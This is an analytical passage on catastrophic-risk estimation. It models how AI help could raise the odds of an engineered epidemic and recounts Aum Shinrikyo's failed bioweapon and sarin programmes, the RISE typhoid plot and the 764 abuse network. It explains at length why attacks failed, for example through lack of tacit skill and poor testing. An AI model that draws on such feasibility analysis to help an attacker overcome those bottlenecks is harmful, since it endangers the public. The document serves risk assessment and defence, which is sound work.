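| Others | 200 million | 0.05% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 per million | 0.0003 → 0.010 |

Without AI help, 1 per cent of the 20 million graduates, or 200,000 people, could make the virus, and 26 per cent of those, or 52,000, could also carry out the attack. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, we should expect about 0.0016 attacks a year. Adding the other two groups raises this to nearly 0.008. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20 per cent, so the annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.15 per cent, or one in 650.

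A hypothetical AI system enables an extra ten in every hundred graduates to make a virus in a controlled trial. It also helps graduates write an attack plan that expert judges consider satisfactory. Without new safeguards, this system would raise the number of people able to carry out an attack from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, averaged over all years, including the many without an epidemic.

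The number of able people rises elevenfold, but the probability rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people are not biologists and, under the model's assumptions, people without a biologist's training are less likely to try. There are still enough of them that biologists' share of the expected attacks falls from about three-quarters without AI help to about a fifth with it, while the graduates account for about three-fifths.

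These results are very uncertain. The 90 per cent range for the probability with AI help runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. That is close to the original result, but the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning in a draft before giving their own figures, which probably pulled them towards it. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

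### How many would try

The share who would try is the hardest of the six quantities to estimate. Righetti counts someone as trying only if they put in at least a month of serious effort. No lone actor has caused an epidemic on purpose, so the only evidence is comparisons with other things.

| Basis for the estimate | Person-years per attempt | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
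| Forecasters' answers about people without expert training | 10 million | 0.1 |
| Recorded attempts to obtain biological agents, by graduates | 100 million | 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate American presidents | 400 million | 0.0025 |
| Past groups and individuals who might have chosen an epidemic | 450 million | 0.002 |
| Extreme beliefs and how often people act on them | 2.1 billion | 0.0005 |

The estimate from recorded attempts starts with 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people sought biological agents other than toxins. About half of those whose education is known had a degree. If that share holds for all 13 cases, six or seven involved graduates. In a population of some 21 million graduates over 30 years, that is about one case per 100 million person-years. Not all of these people would have wanted an epidemic, but some who did are probably missing from the database.

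Rose Hadshar, who also compiled the terrorism rates, made the estimate from past groups by reviewing organisations that had sought unconventional weapons and asking which would have chosen a pandemic agent if they could have made one. Aum Shinrikyo was the only strong case. She also included six possible cases and arrived at about 2.5 cases involving graduates since 1970.

The estimate from beliefs starts with Righetti's guess, based on the size of online communities, that about 330,000 Americans hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic and that 27,000 hold an extreme version. Applying the rates at which other extremists act, and guessing what share of their attacks would involve a pandemic, gives 0.1 attempts a year in the United States, with a range of about 0.006 to 1.7. Because the calculation relies on so many guesses, it mainly shows that the figures in the table are not absurd.

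The forecasters were 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. They estimated that about one in 100,000 biologists would attempt this each year, a far higher rate than for other people. Two forecasters' answers implied a rate of one in 1,000, or 150 biologists a year. Righetti reasonably treated the survey as an upper limit.

From this evidence, the study's main text estimates 0.03 per million for graduates, while the appendix estimates one in a billion (0.001 per million), which is thirty times lower. At least part of the gap seems to come from an error in the main text, which gives the rate of plots against presidents as 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix correctly gives it as one per 400 million, since 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over almost 80 years is about one per 430 million person-years.

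If we use the appendix's figure for everyone except the biologists, and double it in the AI scenario as the model does, AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic from about 0.12 to 0.28 per cent. That is slightly more than double, compared with a sevenfold rise in the published estimate. Most of the remaining probability comes from the biologists, whose rate of 0.3 per million is based on judgement. Righetti argues that people who know the techniques are more likely to think of using them and to expect success, and mentions Bruce Ivins, the American anthrax researcher suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001.

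The lower figure may be too low, because nobody has to report a plot that the police stopped or the plotter abandoned. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. If attempts to start epidemics were equally under-reported, a figure of 0.03 per million would be about right. That guess is defensible, but so is a figure ten times higher or thirty times lower.

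### The number able and the share who try

We can now estimate how often somebody would try to use a destructive technology:

expected attempts per year = number of people able × share who try in a year

If ten million people could use it and 0.03 per million of them tried each year, there would be 0.3 attempts a year, or about one every three years. The chance of at least one attempt would be 26 per cent in a single year and 95 per cent over a decade. The next table varies both numbers, using the appendix's rate and the main text's separate rates for graduates and biologists.

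| People able | 0.001 per million try | 0.03 per million try | 0.3 per million try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |

If 100,000 people could release a destructive AI agent, even the highest rate would give only one attempt about every 33 years, but if 100 million could, the lowest rate would give one every ten years. Most of these attempts might fail.

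Wider access mainly changes the number of people able to act, which can grow very quickly. The model has more than 100 graduates for every biologist, so a tool that lets even a small share of graduates do a biologist's work adds many people at once. Willingness has changed less in the past. For example, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, an increase that was large by the standards of terrorism but only threefold. The Covid-19 pandemic does not seem to have made the Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

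The two numbers can affect each other, though, because people are more likely to try something they expect to work. The model therefore doubles the share of graduates who try when AI helps them. Righetti found that expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if the only change were that 10 per cent of graduates could make a virus, and below 33,000 if the only change were that one graduate per million tried. With both changes together, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

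Willingness could also grow even if ability didn't. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a future in which simulated atrocities become popular entertainment, talk of destroying humanity spreads under cover of humour, and more people come to mean it. Some would want justice for past wrongs, some would want AI to replace humans, and some would enjoy the power of killing everyone. This scenario isn't a forecast from data. But if the need for chaos rises and falls with circumstances, we shouldn't assume that the share of people who try will stay constant.

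Using 0.03 per million for AI agents would mean assuming that people are as likely to release a destructive agent as to try to make an epidemic virus. We have no evidence for that, and the effort involved could be very different. Drawing on bomb plots and forecasters' opinions, Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, about a third would spend three months and a twelfth would spend a year. (Studies of diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions served as a rough check.)

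Starting an agent might take an afternoon. The estimate does not cover efforts that short, but if the same pattern held, about thirty times as many people would spend a day on an attack as would spend a month, and the share who try would be close to one per million. The extra people would be the least determined. That would usually make them fail with a virus, but it would matter less with an agent, which would do most of the work itself.

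Other differences could raise or lower the share. Someone set on mass death may doubt that an agent would achieve it and choose another weapon. But some people might start a destructive agent as a stunt, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing a month of laboratory work for that reason. Nobody has estimated how often programmers want to cause a catastrophe, so the biologists' high rate has no obvious equivalent.

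The number of people able to cause mass death could also rise more suddenly with agents than in the virus model. In that model, each person's chance of success depends largely on their own skill, so better tools add able people gradually. People running copies of the same agent would all have access to much the same abilities. As long as no available agent could cause mass death, almost no one could do it this way, however many people tried. Once such an agent became available, the number could quickly rise to include almost everyone who could run it.

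## What did Aum Shinrikyo achieve with money, scientists and a wish for catastrophe?

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect with thousands of members, perhaps a billion dollars, and a leader who came to believe that most of humanity had to die. Between 1990 and 1995 its members repeatedly tried to kill large numbers of people with biological and chemical weapons. The biological weapons killed nobody, but nerve gas killed 22 people in two attacks and injured thousands more.

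Much of what outsiders know about these weapons comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues. They interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons*, a report published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2011). Bleek, who helped with the early stages of the research, summarises their findings on the biological programme in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Before their research, apparently nobody had questioned the key members about that programme in detail, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the weapons that had killed people.

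The evidence on Aum's biological programme still has gaps. Seiichi Endo, who led the programme, refused to be interviewed, and Japan executed him in 2018. *Anthrax revisited* (2023), a review of the history of anthrax, notes that only parts of the evidence are public.

### From saving the world to fighting it

Shoko Asahara, the partially sighted son of a poor family, started a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* describes how his teaching changed over the next decade. In 1985 Asahara said the god Shiva had given him the task of saving the world, and after a visit to India the next year he claimed to be enlightened. He predicted a catastrophe by the end of the century, brought on by materialism, environmental ruin and bad karma. At first he thought his followers could prevent it if enough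 people became enlightened.

Aum required its most committed members to leave their families, fast and perform punishing exercises, which put most people off. In the autumn of 1988 Asahara lost patience and began beating members who held back, including his wife. That autumn a member died during the exercises, and the leaders secretly burned the body to avoid a scandal. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped with the cover-up, lost his faith and decided to leave and make the death public. In early 1989 other members killed him on Asahara's orders.

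Asahara justified this murder with a doctrine called *poa*. The word originally meant a ritual that helps a dead person's spirit towards a better rebirth, but Asahara extended it to killing. He argued that Taguchi was about to damage Aum, a sin that would send him to hell for ages, so killing him first was a kindness. Aum also taught that everyone outside the sect was heading for hell because of the bad karma of ordinary life, so the argument could justify killing almost anyone.

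Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who interviewed former members, made this reasoning central to *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). Publishers Weekly wrote in its review that Aum turned violence into "a form of altruistic murder". At least one killer seems to have experienced it that way. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, said he felt elated when Asahara chose him to help kill Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of members. The killers murdered Sakamoto, his wife and his baby son in November 1989.

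Three months later Asahara and other members stood for parliament. They all lost badly, and the media mocked them. Asahara blamed a conspiracy. At a seminar in Okinawa that spring, he announced that a global apocalypse was now inevitable and only the very few who followed his teachings would survive it. Aum began work on biological weapons at about the same time.

Aum had already killed four people before its election defeat, so the defeat can't explain the violence itself. It had also published books prophesying the destruction of the world, and Asahara had asked his disciples to name the most potent poison while planning Sakamoto's murder. The World Religions and Spirituality Project argues that the violence came mainly from problems inside the group, and that its quarrels with outsiders made matters worse. Bleek treats the election as the trigger for Aum's change from planning to survive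 the apocalypse to planning to start it, and the timing fits. The election seems to have made Aum willing to kill not only individuals who threatened it but also the wider public that had rejected it.

Lifton's book is less helpful on this sequence. According to Radicalisation Research, an academic website, the book explains the affair mainly through psychology, especially Asahara's, and contains little about how events changed the group. Those events included deaths that the leaders had to hide, and each new crime gave them more to hide.

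### Members, money and ministries

Aum had about 4,000 members in 1989 and perhaps 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It also attracted a large following in Russia, where it bought weapons. Only about 1,100 of the Japanese members had given up ordinary life to live in its communes. About a dozen of them, from Asahara's inner circle, carried out the murders and the chemical and biological attacks.

Many senior members had professional qualifications or degrees from elite universities. They included Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who took part in the subway attack, the lawyer Yoshinobu Aoyama, and Masami Tsuchiya, a science graduate who worked on the nerve gas. Fumihiro Joyu, Aum's former spokesman, explained the attraction in an interview quoted in Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan*. Asahara told recruits that in an ordinary company they would be part of the crowd, whereas with him they could be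 "someone important that would go down in history". Joyu stayed even though, by his own account, he had begun to doubt Asahara's claims by 1989 and thought that many others felt the same.

These people all joined Aum because it promised enlightenment and the rescue of the world, not to make weapons, and its leaders gradually involved them in crime. Bleek suggests that committing minor crimes made members less reluctant to commit worse ones, and that their guilt made it hard to leave. This helps to explain how Aum got round the shortage of people willing to help with mass killing. Asahara found a chemist who wanted salvation, then changed his teaching so that salvation required killing.

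A US Senate subcommittee put Aum's total resources in 1995 at more than $1 billion, while the glossary published with Bleek's study gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion. As a registered religion, Aum had tax exemptions, and it owned a publishing company, a hospital and about two dozen properties in Japan. Not all of this wealth can have been easy to spend, since in February 1995 members kidnapped a member's brother, an estate agent, apparently to extort money for the sect. He died soon afterwards.

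The leaders spent a good deal of money on fantasies. They bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium for nuclear weapons. Several members visited an archive of Nikola Tesla's papers in Serbia to look for a way to cause earthquakes. The group also bought a Soviet military helicopter and tried to manufacture its own assault rifles.

Aum promoted members for showing devotion to Asahara and enduring extreme exercises, which are poor criteria for choosing the head of a laboratory. A few senior disciples passed on his orders and kept parts of the organisation from knowing about one another, so even some high-ranking members did not know how large the weapons programme was. The senior disciples also competed for Asahara's favour, sometimes by suggesting people to kill. In June 1994 Aum declared its independence from Japan and set up its own government, with 22 ministries and Asahara as "sacred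 ruler".

### The biological programme

Aum first tried to make a biological weapon from botulinum toxin, an extremely powerful poison produced by bacteria. Its members avoided the recognised suppliers of bacteria, presumably because they feared the police could trace a purchase. Bleek thinks they most likely never obtained or isolated the right organism. By one member's account, they nevertheless produced about 450 tonnes of liquid, a figure Bleek finds hard to believe.

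Aum's members had good reasons to suspect that their botulinum toxin didn't work. Tests on mice showed no clear effect, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it did not become ill. Yet in 1990 they sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Tokyo's main international airport and two American naval bases. Nobody was harmed, and the police didn't notice.

That autumn the police arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently, unaware that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on it. Asahara's followers assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological programme did not recover until 1992, more than a year later.

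The work resumed with aims as ambitious as before. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) describes a trip that Asahara and 16 doctors and nurses made to Zaire in 1993, though the World Religions and Spirituality Project dates it to October 1992. They called it a medical mission, but their real purpose was to learn about the Ebola virus and, if possible, bring some back. They seem to have returned without it.

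Aum now focused mainly on anthrax, a disease caused by bacteria. In the summer of 1993 members sprayed a liquid containing the bacteria from the roof of their eight-storey headquarters in Kameido, a crowded part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a terrible smell, and 118 of them contacted the local environmental health office on 1 July alone. Officials asked to inspect the building, but Aum refused. The officials photographed the mist, collected some of the fluid and stored it in a refrigerator. The next day Asahara agreed to the residents' demands to stop and leave the building. When officials got inside two weeks later, the equipment was gone.

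*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports tests on the one remaining sample, done more than six years after the attack. The sample contained a strain that Japanese vets use to vaccinate animals and that is generally harmless to healthy people. The researchers also telephoned 39 clinics and hospitals serving the area of about 7,000 people where the smell had been worst. No doctor remembered a case of anthrax or an unexplained serious lung disease.

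Two key members told Danzig and colleagues that the group had known the strain was harmless and had planned to make it dangerous by genetic engineering. Bleek thinks such engineering was almost certainly beyond them. If these members were telling the truth, Aum sprayed a Tokyo neighbourhood with the bacteria without evidence that the engineering had worked.

Sources disagree about how many biological attacks Aum attempted. The glossary published with Bleek's study lists six failed attacks, while *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025), a paper about an American case, refers to ten. Asahara explained the failures by deciding that the American government had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

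### Nerve gas in Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum's members worked on both chemical and biological weapons, and relied increasingly on the chemical ones as their biological attacks failed. In 1993 they made sarin, a nerve agent. Asahara mentioned it in sermons, and his followers sang songs praising it.

On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, in central Japan, to try to kill judges hearing a case that involved the sect. According to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, the attack killed eight people and injured 140. The agency, which monitors the sect's successors, takes its figures from the criminal trials. Some other accounts give seven dead and more than 500 injured.

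Evidence linking Aum to the attack slowly accumulated, and Japanese newspapers reported traces of sarin near its main commune. By March 1995 the police were preparing to raid Aum's premises. Asahara learned of this on 18 March and ordered his followers to prepare sarin for an attack on Tokyo. They attacked two days later, during the morning rush hour, on five trains that passed through the station serving the main government district and national police headquarters.

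Published death tolls for the Tokyo attack range from 11 to 14, and the current figure is 14. *Victims voice fears 30 years after Tokyo sarin subway attack* (Hiyama) explains that 13 people had died by the time of the official count, and a fourteenth victim, who had suffered severe brain damage, died in 2020. More than 5,800 injured people received official compensation, while *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (Jiji Press, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,000.

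The attack delayed the police by no more than two days. They raided Aum's buildings on 22 March and arrested hundreds of members over the following months, including Asahara in May. Between 80 and 90 per cent of members left. Courts convicted more than a hundred people and sentenced 13 to death, and Japan executed all 13 in July 2018.

Hiyama reports an estimate that about 1,600 people still belong to successor groups. Japan has kept these groups under surveillance since 2000. Officials can inspect their buildings, and the groups must report their members and assets. On 2 November 2026 the Public Security Intelligence Agency asked for a ninth renewal of the surveillance. *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports the agency's claim that Asahara still has absolute influence over all three main groups and that they retain teachings that encourage killing.

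The World Religions and Spirituality Project, in contrast, says that the remaining believers have renounced violence. The agency has to argue that the groups are dangerous to keep its powers over them, but its inspectors still find photographs of Asahara and recordings of his sermons. Devotion to him does not prove that his followers plan to kill again. The groups have not carried out an attack, although they have existed for far longer than Aum had before its first murder.

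### Why so much effort achieved so little

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two programmes is that biology requires more tacit knowledge than chemistry. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the report, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). With chemical weapons, he said, someone with the right training can "follow the recipe". Endo had studied veterinary medicine and then viruses, but he lacked practical experience with the bacteria he had to work with.

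The American anthrax letters of 2001 support this explanation. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. If the FBI was right to suspect Bruce Ivins, one experienced anthrax researcher did more harm with the disease than an organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars. (Ivins died before he could stand trial.)

Secrecy made it difficult for Aum to look for a better biologist. Asahara trusted only a small circle with his plans, and the leaders couldn't consult outside experts or advertise for one. They had to rely on specialists who had happened to join and had then proved loyal enough. Aum's chemical programme may therefore have been more successful partly because the group happened to attract a suitable chemist but no suitable bacteriologist.

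The inner circle was a dozen people out of 10,000, which is about one member in 800, or about one in 90 of those who lived in the communes. Its size reflects how few people Asahara trusted. We can't tell how many more would have agreed to kill, because the leaders didn't tell most of the others what was going on. Some worked in the weapons plants without knowing what they were making.

Poor testing hurt Aum's weapons program at least as much as lack of skill. A competent team would have stopped after the tests on mice and tried to find out what was wrong. Aum sprayed the liquid over Tokyo, and when that failed it tried a different disease. None of the sources reports a member telling Asahara plainly that the weapons didn't work. Members had strong reasons not to, because he claimed to possess absolute truth, followers had killed people who defied him, and ambitious rivals were competing for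 his approval. It is reasonable to infer from how the group worked that fear kept bad news from reaching him, but he knew about the failures themselves, since he came up with a theory to explain them.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames similar problems for failures elsewhere in the weapons programme: unchecked fantasy, constraints imposed by the group's ideology, and capricious leadership. Danzig and colleagues found no outside event that explained why Aum revived its biological work in 1992, and Bleek attributes the decision to Asahara's whims. Asahara also moved his predicted date for the final war from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995, which left his scientists less and less time.

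Police pressure made the haste worse, with mixed results. In 1990 the arrests led Aum to dismantle its laboratories. In 1995 the threat of a raid led it to attack the subway with hastily made sarin. *Destroying the World to Save It*, Corker's review of Lifton's book, quotes Lifton's belief that a purer gas would have killed many more people. So the approaching raid probably both caused the attack and reduced its death toll. The police might have prevented the attack by acting sooner or keeping their plans secret, but if they had waited, Aum would have had time to make something worse.

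Correcting any one of these faults might not have been enough. Bleek calls the biological failure overdetermined, meaning several causes were each sufficient for it. If Aum had obtained a dangerous organism, its members would probably have struggled to grow it. If they had grown it, they would almost certainly have infected themselves, and their methods of spreading it would have reached few other people. Because an attacker must solve all of these problems, a defender can prevent an attack if even one remains unsolved.

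### Extinction or a war with survivors

Aum appears to have been an apocalyptic group rather than an omnicidal actor, because Asahara wanted most people, but not everyone, to die. From 1990 onwards he taught that his followers would survive the final war, and his appointment of 22 ministries suggests that he expected there to be people left to govern. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that he expected to emerge from the catastrophe as a new Christ. Members testified after their arrest that they had hoped the anthrax attack in Kameido would start a world war and that Asahara would end up ruling the world.

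Aum did not seek human extinction, which limits what we can learn from it about people who do, but its plans were still dangerous. Asahara expected only "very few" survivors, and the doctrine of *poa* set no upper limit on the number of people his followers could kill. Kallenborn and Ackerman count the group as existential terrorists because a worldwide collapse of civilisation is enough to meet their definition.

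The plan also depended on governments going to war. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so without a war, even a successful attack in Tokyo would have been a local disaster. A shorter article by Kallenborn and Ackerman, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, says that Aum wanted to provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two years before the anthrax attack, so if this was ever a definite plan, it must have changed. The sources don't explain why a disease outbreak in Japan would have led anyone to start a nuclear war, and Japan responded to the deadly subway attack with arrests.

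Aum's lethal attacks also had narrower aims than the catastrophe it prophesied. The victims before 1990 were a defector, a lawyer and the lawyer's family. The Matsumoto attack targeted judges. The authorities believe Asahara ordered the subway attack to distract investigators, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project also considers this more likely than an attempt to begin the final war. By 1995 the two motives were hard to separate, because Asahara taught that the police and the courts belonged to the forces of evil he was fighting. Still, most of the deaths from the weapons he had ordered for the end of the world came in attempts to keep him out of court and prison.

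### Failure and impunity

People who think terrorists are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe can point to how little Aum achieved with its resources. Very few violent groups will ever have so much money, so many graduates, a private compound and five years to try, yet Aum killed fewer people than many attackers have killed with ordinary bombs. Its biological programme, the only part that might conceivably have led to an epidemic, achieved nothing. No other group has made an attempt on the same scale in the three decades since.

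The Aum case may have made experts too worried about similar groups. Before September 2001, some officials thought that small apocalyptic sects with chemical and biological weapons would be the future of terrorism. The Japanese media spent years looking for the "next Aum" and gave that label to groups that had shown no sign of violence. Reader (2012) notes in *Globally Aum* that for security services Aum has remained the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism, even though more conventional attacks have been the greater threat.

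Aum's failed biological attacks are very weak evidence of how a better team would do. Suppose that Aum made ten attacks, each with the same independent chance of success. Even if that chance were 26 per cent, all ten would fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.74<sup>10</sup>), so ten failures alone can't rule out a fairly high rate of success. But Aum's attempts weren't independent, because the same team made the same kinds of mistake each time. They resemble two trials, one for each disease agent, more than ten, which makes the evidence weaker still.

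Danzig and colleagues compared the world's position to Russian roulette, with many chambers empty but some loaded. Aum's biological programme, which failed, was an empty chamber. The comparison usefully separates how often groups try from how likely each is to succeed, and we can't learn much about either from a single case.

Aum also lasted a worryingly long time. Its members first committed murder in early 1989, and the police did not raid their main commune until March 1995. In those six years, a lawyer investigating the sect disappeared with his family, trucks sprayed a supposed poison around the capital, and a foul mist covered a neighbourhood of Tokyo. Local officials had a sample of the anthrax in a refrigerator, but no one tested it for bacteria because they didn't suspect a weapon. The gas attack in Matsumoto came almost a year later, and Aum still remained free for nearly nine months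 after that.

Bleek blames inept policing and the strict legal protection that Japan gave to religious organisations. Aum's leaders learned that they could fail without being punished, so they could keep trying until something worked. Bleek concludes that failed attacks may be a warning of more successful ones, and that a firm response to a group's early crimes may prevent later ones. That seems right for Aum, whose members left bodies, missing people and angry neighbours long before they made any sarin. The conclusion is less reassuring for a group or individual whose preparations involve no noticeable crimes.

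Aum's money paid for land, equipment and a helicopter, but it couldn't buy a bacteriologist who would keep its plans secret or an adviser willing to tell Asahara that he was wrong. The lack of such people protected Tokyo better than the police did. It would matter less to a future group if some technology, perhaps an AI agent, could supply the skills the group would otherwise have to recruit.

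## How do other groups, online networks and lone individuals organise?

Aum Shinrikyo recruited people who wanted enlightenment, and only later drew a few of them into killing. Few other groups that want mass death have had thousands of devotees to choose from. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the trade-off they face between motive and means, in which individuals rarely have the means to cause extinction and few ideologies could unite a group in wanting it. People also join violent groups out of family loyalty, love for a member or a taste for excitement, but Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that these motives would lead many people to accept the destruction of the world.

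If they are right, groups that want human extinction should be small and short-lived, and individuals who want it should be poorly equipped. Past cases mostly fit this pattern. Recent online networks fit it less well, because their members cooperate in cruel acts without sharing much of a doctrine.

### A student cell in Chicago

In January 1972 the Chicago police arrested two students, Steven Pera, 18, and Allen Schwander, 19, on suspicion of planning to infect the city's water with typhoid. They had founded RISE, a group that hoped to kill off humanity and begin again with a chosen few. According to Tucker's *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (1999), they first meant to kill almost everyone in the world, but later narrowed their plan to the residents of five states around Chicago. The journalist Brendan Koerner writes that Schwander wanted RISE to consist of eight couples.

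RISE had almost no resources of its own. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) reports that Pera dropped all his college courses except biology, which gave him access to a laboratory. He also volunteered at a hospital laboratory. When the staff found that he was growing bacteria unrelated to their research, they destroyed the cultures and made him leave. Schwander was a risky partner in a secret plot because police had arrested him three times in the previous five months for other offences.

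The group had seven or eight members when two new recruits went to the police. Each had received two injections against typhoid and was due a third. Officers put guards on the main water plants and arrested the founders two days later, believing the attack was only days away. Pera and Schwander skipped bail and fled to Cuba. Pera later came home and received five years' probation, while the Cubans imprisoned Schwander for "counterrevolutionary activities".

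RISE's plan for its members to survive probably helped to expose the group. The founders needed couples to repopulate the Earth, and the couples needed injections, so new members had to learn about the plot before the founders knew whether they could trust them. A group that intended everyone to die, including its own members, could have limited recruitment to people whose skills it needed.

Each extra recruit makes a secret harder to keep. If every recruit independently had a 10 per cent chance of going to the police, a plot with five recruits would stay secret 59 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). With the fourteen recruits Schwander's plan required, the figure would be 23 per cent. Two of RISE's five or six recruits went to the police, though they went together and one may have persuaded the other.

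Accounts also differ on what RISE believed. The local prosecutor called it a white racist organisation that hoped to found a "new master race", whereas Tucker attributes the plot to radical environmentalism and the drug culture of the 1960s. At least two recruits did not share the founders' beliefs strongly enough to let a city drink water contaminated with typhoid. This supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument, since even a group this small could not maintain a shared wish for mass death.

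### A closed community and a shared label

Heaven's Gate had much less trouble keeping its members. Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles began gathering followers in the 1970s, and the group lasted for more than twenty years, even though Nettles died in 1985. Members left their families, lived together under detailed rules and, by the 1990s, earned money by designing websites. In March 1997, thirty-nine members, including Applewhite, were still committed enough to die together.

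Heaven's Gate had much of what an omnicidal plot would need, including money, patience, obedience and members who accepted their own deaths. But its members had no reason to hurt anyone else, because they saw their bodies as containers they could leave for better ones. A belief that makes one's own death attractive can evidently last for decades in a group. If Applewhite had taught that other people also needed help to leave, the group would have been far more dangerous. Aum's leader made a similar change when he redefined murder as a favour to the victim.

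Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, roughly "Individuals Tending towards the Wild") is closer to a label than a group. The name became known in Mexico in 2011, when a parcel bomb injured two academics at a university near Mexico City. The bombers opposed nanotechnology and admired Ted Kaczynski. Later statements under the same name rejected revolution, praised indiscriminate attacks and expressed contempt for humanity as a whole. People in several other countries then began to claim attacks in the name of ITS, including a 2019 bombing that injured five people at a bus stop in Santiago, Chile. A Chilean court later convicted one man of that bombing and others.

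People can share such a label without a headquarters or meetings, and users who have never met can't betray one another. But each user has only their own skills, and the attacks have remained small. Anyone can also make false claims under the name. In 2017 ITS claimed to have killed a young woman who died on the campus of Mexico's national university, but a court convicted her boyfriend. Someone who believed every ITS statement would greatly overestimate what its users had done.

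### 764 and similar networks

Since 2025 American authorities have used the term "nihilistic violent extremism" largely for loose online networks. The best known is 764, which a Texas teenager started around 2021 and named after the first digits of his ZIP code. It is part of a wider online scene called the Com, short for "community", which also includes fraudsters and hackers.

The Department of Justice's *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network ‘764’ Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026) describes how the network's leaders used encrypted services to enforce rules, issue instructions and control who could join. Recruits had to produce abusive "content", which earned them status, and the leaders excluded anyone who did not. Prasan Nepal, one of the two core leaders, pleaded guilty in October 2026, aged 21, to conspiring to sexually exploit a child. He was about 16 when the conduct began.

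These rules serve some of the same functions as an ideology. Status encourages members to commit more extreme acts, and a recruit who has committed a crime to join has a strong reason to avoid the police. Kallenborn and Ackerman may therefore underestimate how well people can cooperate in violence without an ideology. But their argument was about destroying the world, whereas members of 764 cooperate mainly in tormenting individual children. Status is also a poor reward for causing extinction, because nobody would be left to admire the person responsible.

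The number of investigations has risen quickly. In May 2025 the FBI had more than 250 tied to the online network 764, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). By December there were more than 350 into 764 and other nihilistic groups, according to *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a study by NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre in Nebraska. In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism. *US* (2026), a report of the hearing by the Indian news agency IANS, puts the increase that year at about 85 per cent.

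These figures probably don't all measure the same thing. An 85 per cent rise to 1,474 implies about 800 cases at the start of 2026, more than twice the figure for December 2025. The larger total may include people with no link to a named network. Some of the growth must reflect closer attention, since the category was new in 2025 and the FBI has since created a unit for these cases. An investigation may also end without a charge.

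Many of the suspects are children. Raw Story, an American news site, describes a 12-year-old in Wisconsin who went on an arson spree that researchers thought was an initiation into 764. Al Jazeera's *What is nihilistic violent extremism, blamed for most mass shootings in US?* (2025) reports that the FBI applied the nihilistic label to a 14-year-old in Oregon whom it accused of planning a bombing and mass shooting at a shopping mall. Some members are older, including a 47-year-old in AlterNet's *How Trump's DOJ plans to fight extremists*. Most victims are between 10 and 17, and NCITE reports an estimate of thousands of victims worldwide.

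Most known offences involve coercion. Members befriend someone online, obtain compromising material, and use threats and shame to demand more. Some offences come closer to misanthropic killing. Raw Story also describes a 20-year-old man in Minnesota who stabbed a homeless woman, laughed as he confessed, and was upset to learn that she would live. An 18-year-old in California broadcast himself stabbing a restaurant worker. Of all these examples, only the plot against the mall was an attempt at mass killing, and it targeted one building.

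In April 2025 the Justice Department nevertheless said that 764's goals included "the downfall of the current world order". The FBI is more cautious about individual members and says that some take part for sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging. The charges don't establish each member's motives. NCITE explains that prosecutors were limited in the charges they could bring because the United States, unlike Canada, had not listed 764 as a terrorist organisation. A member charged only with abusing children might therefore also want society to collapse.

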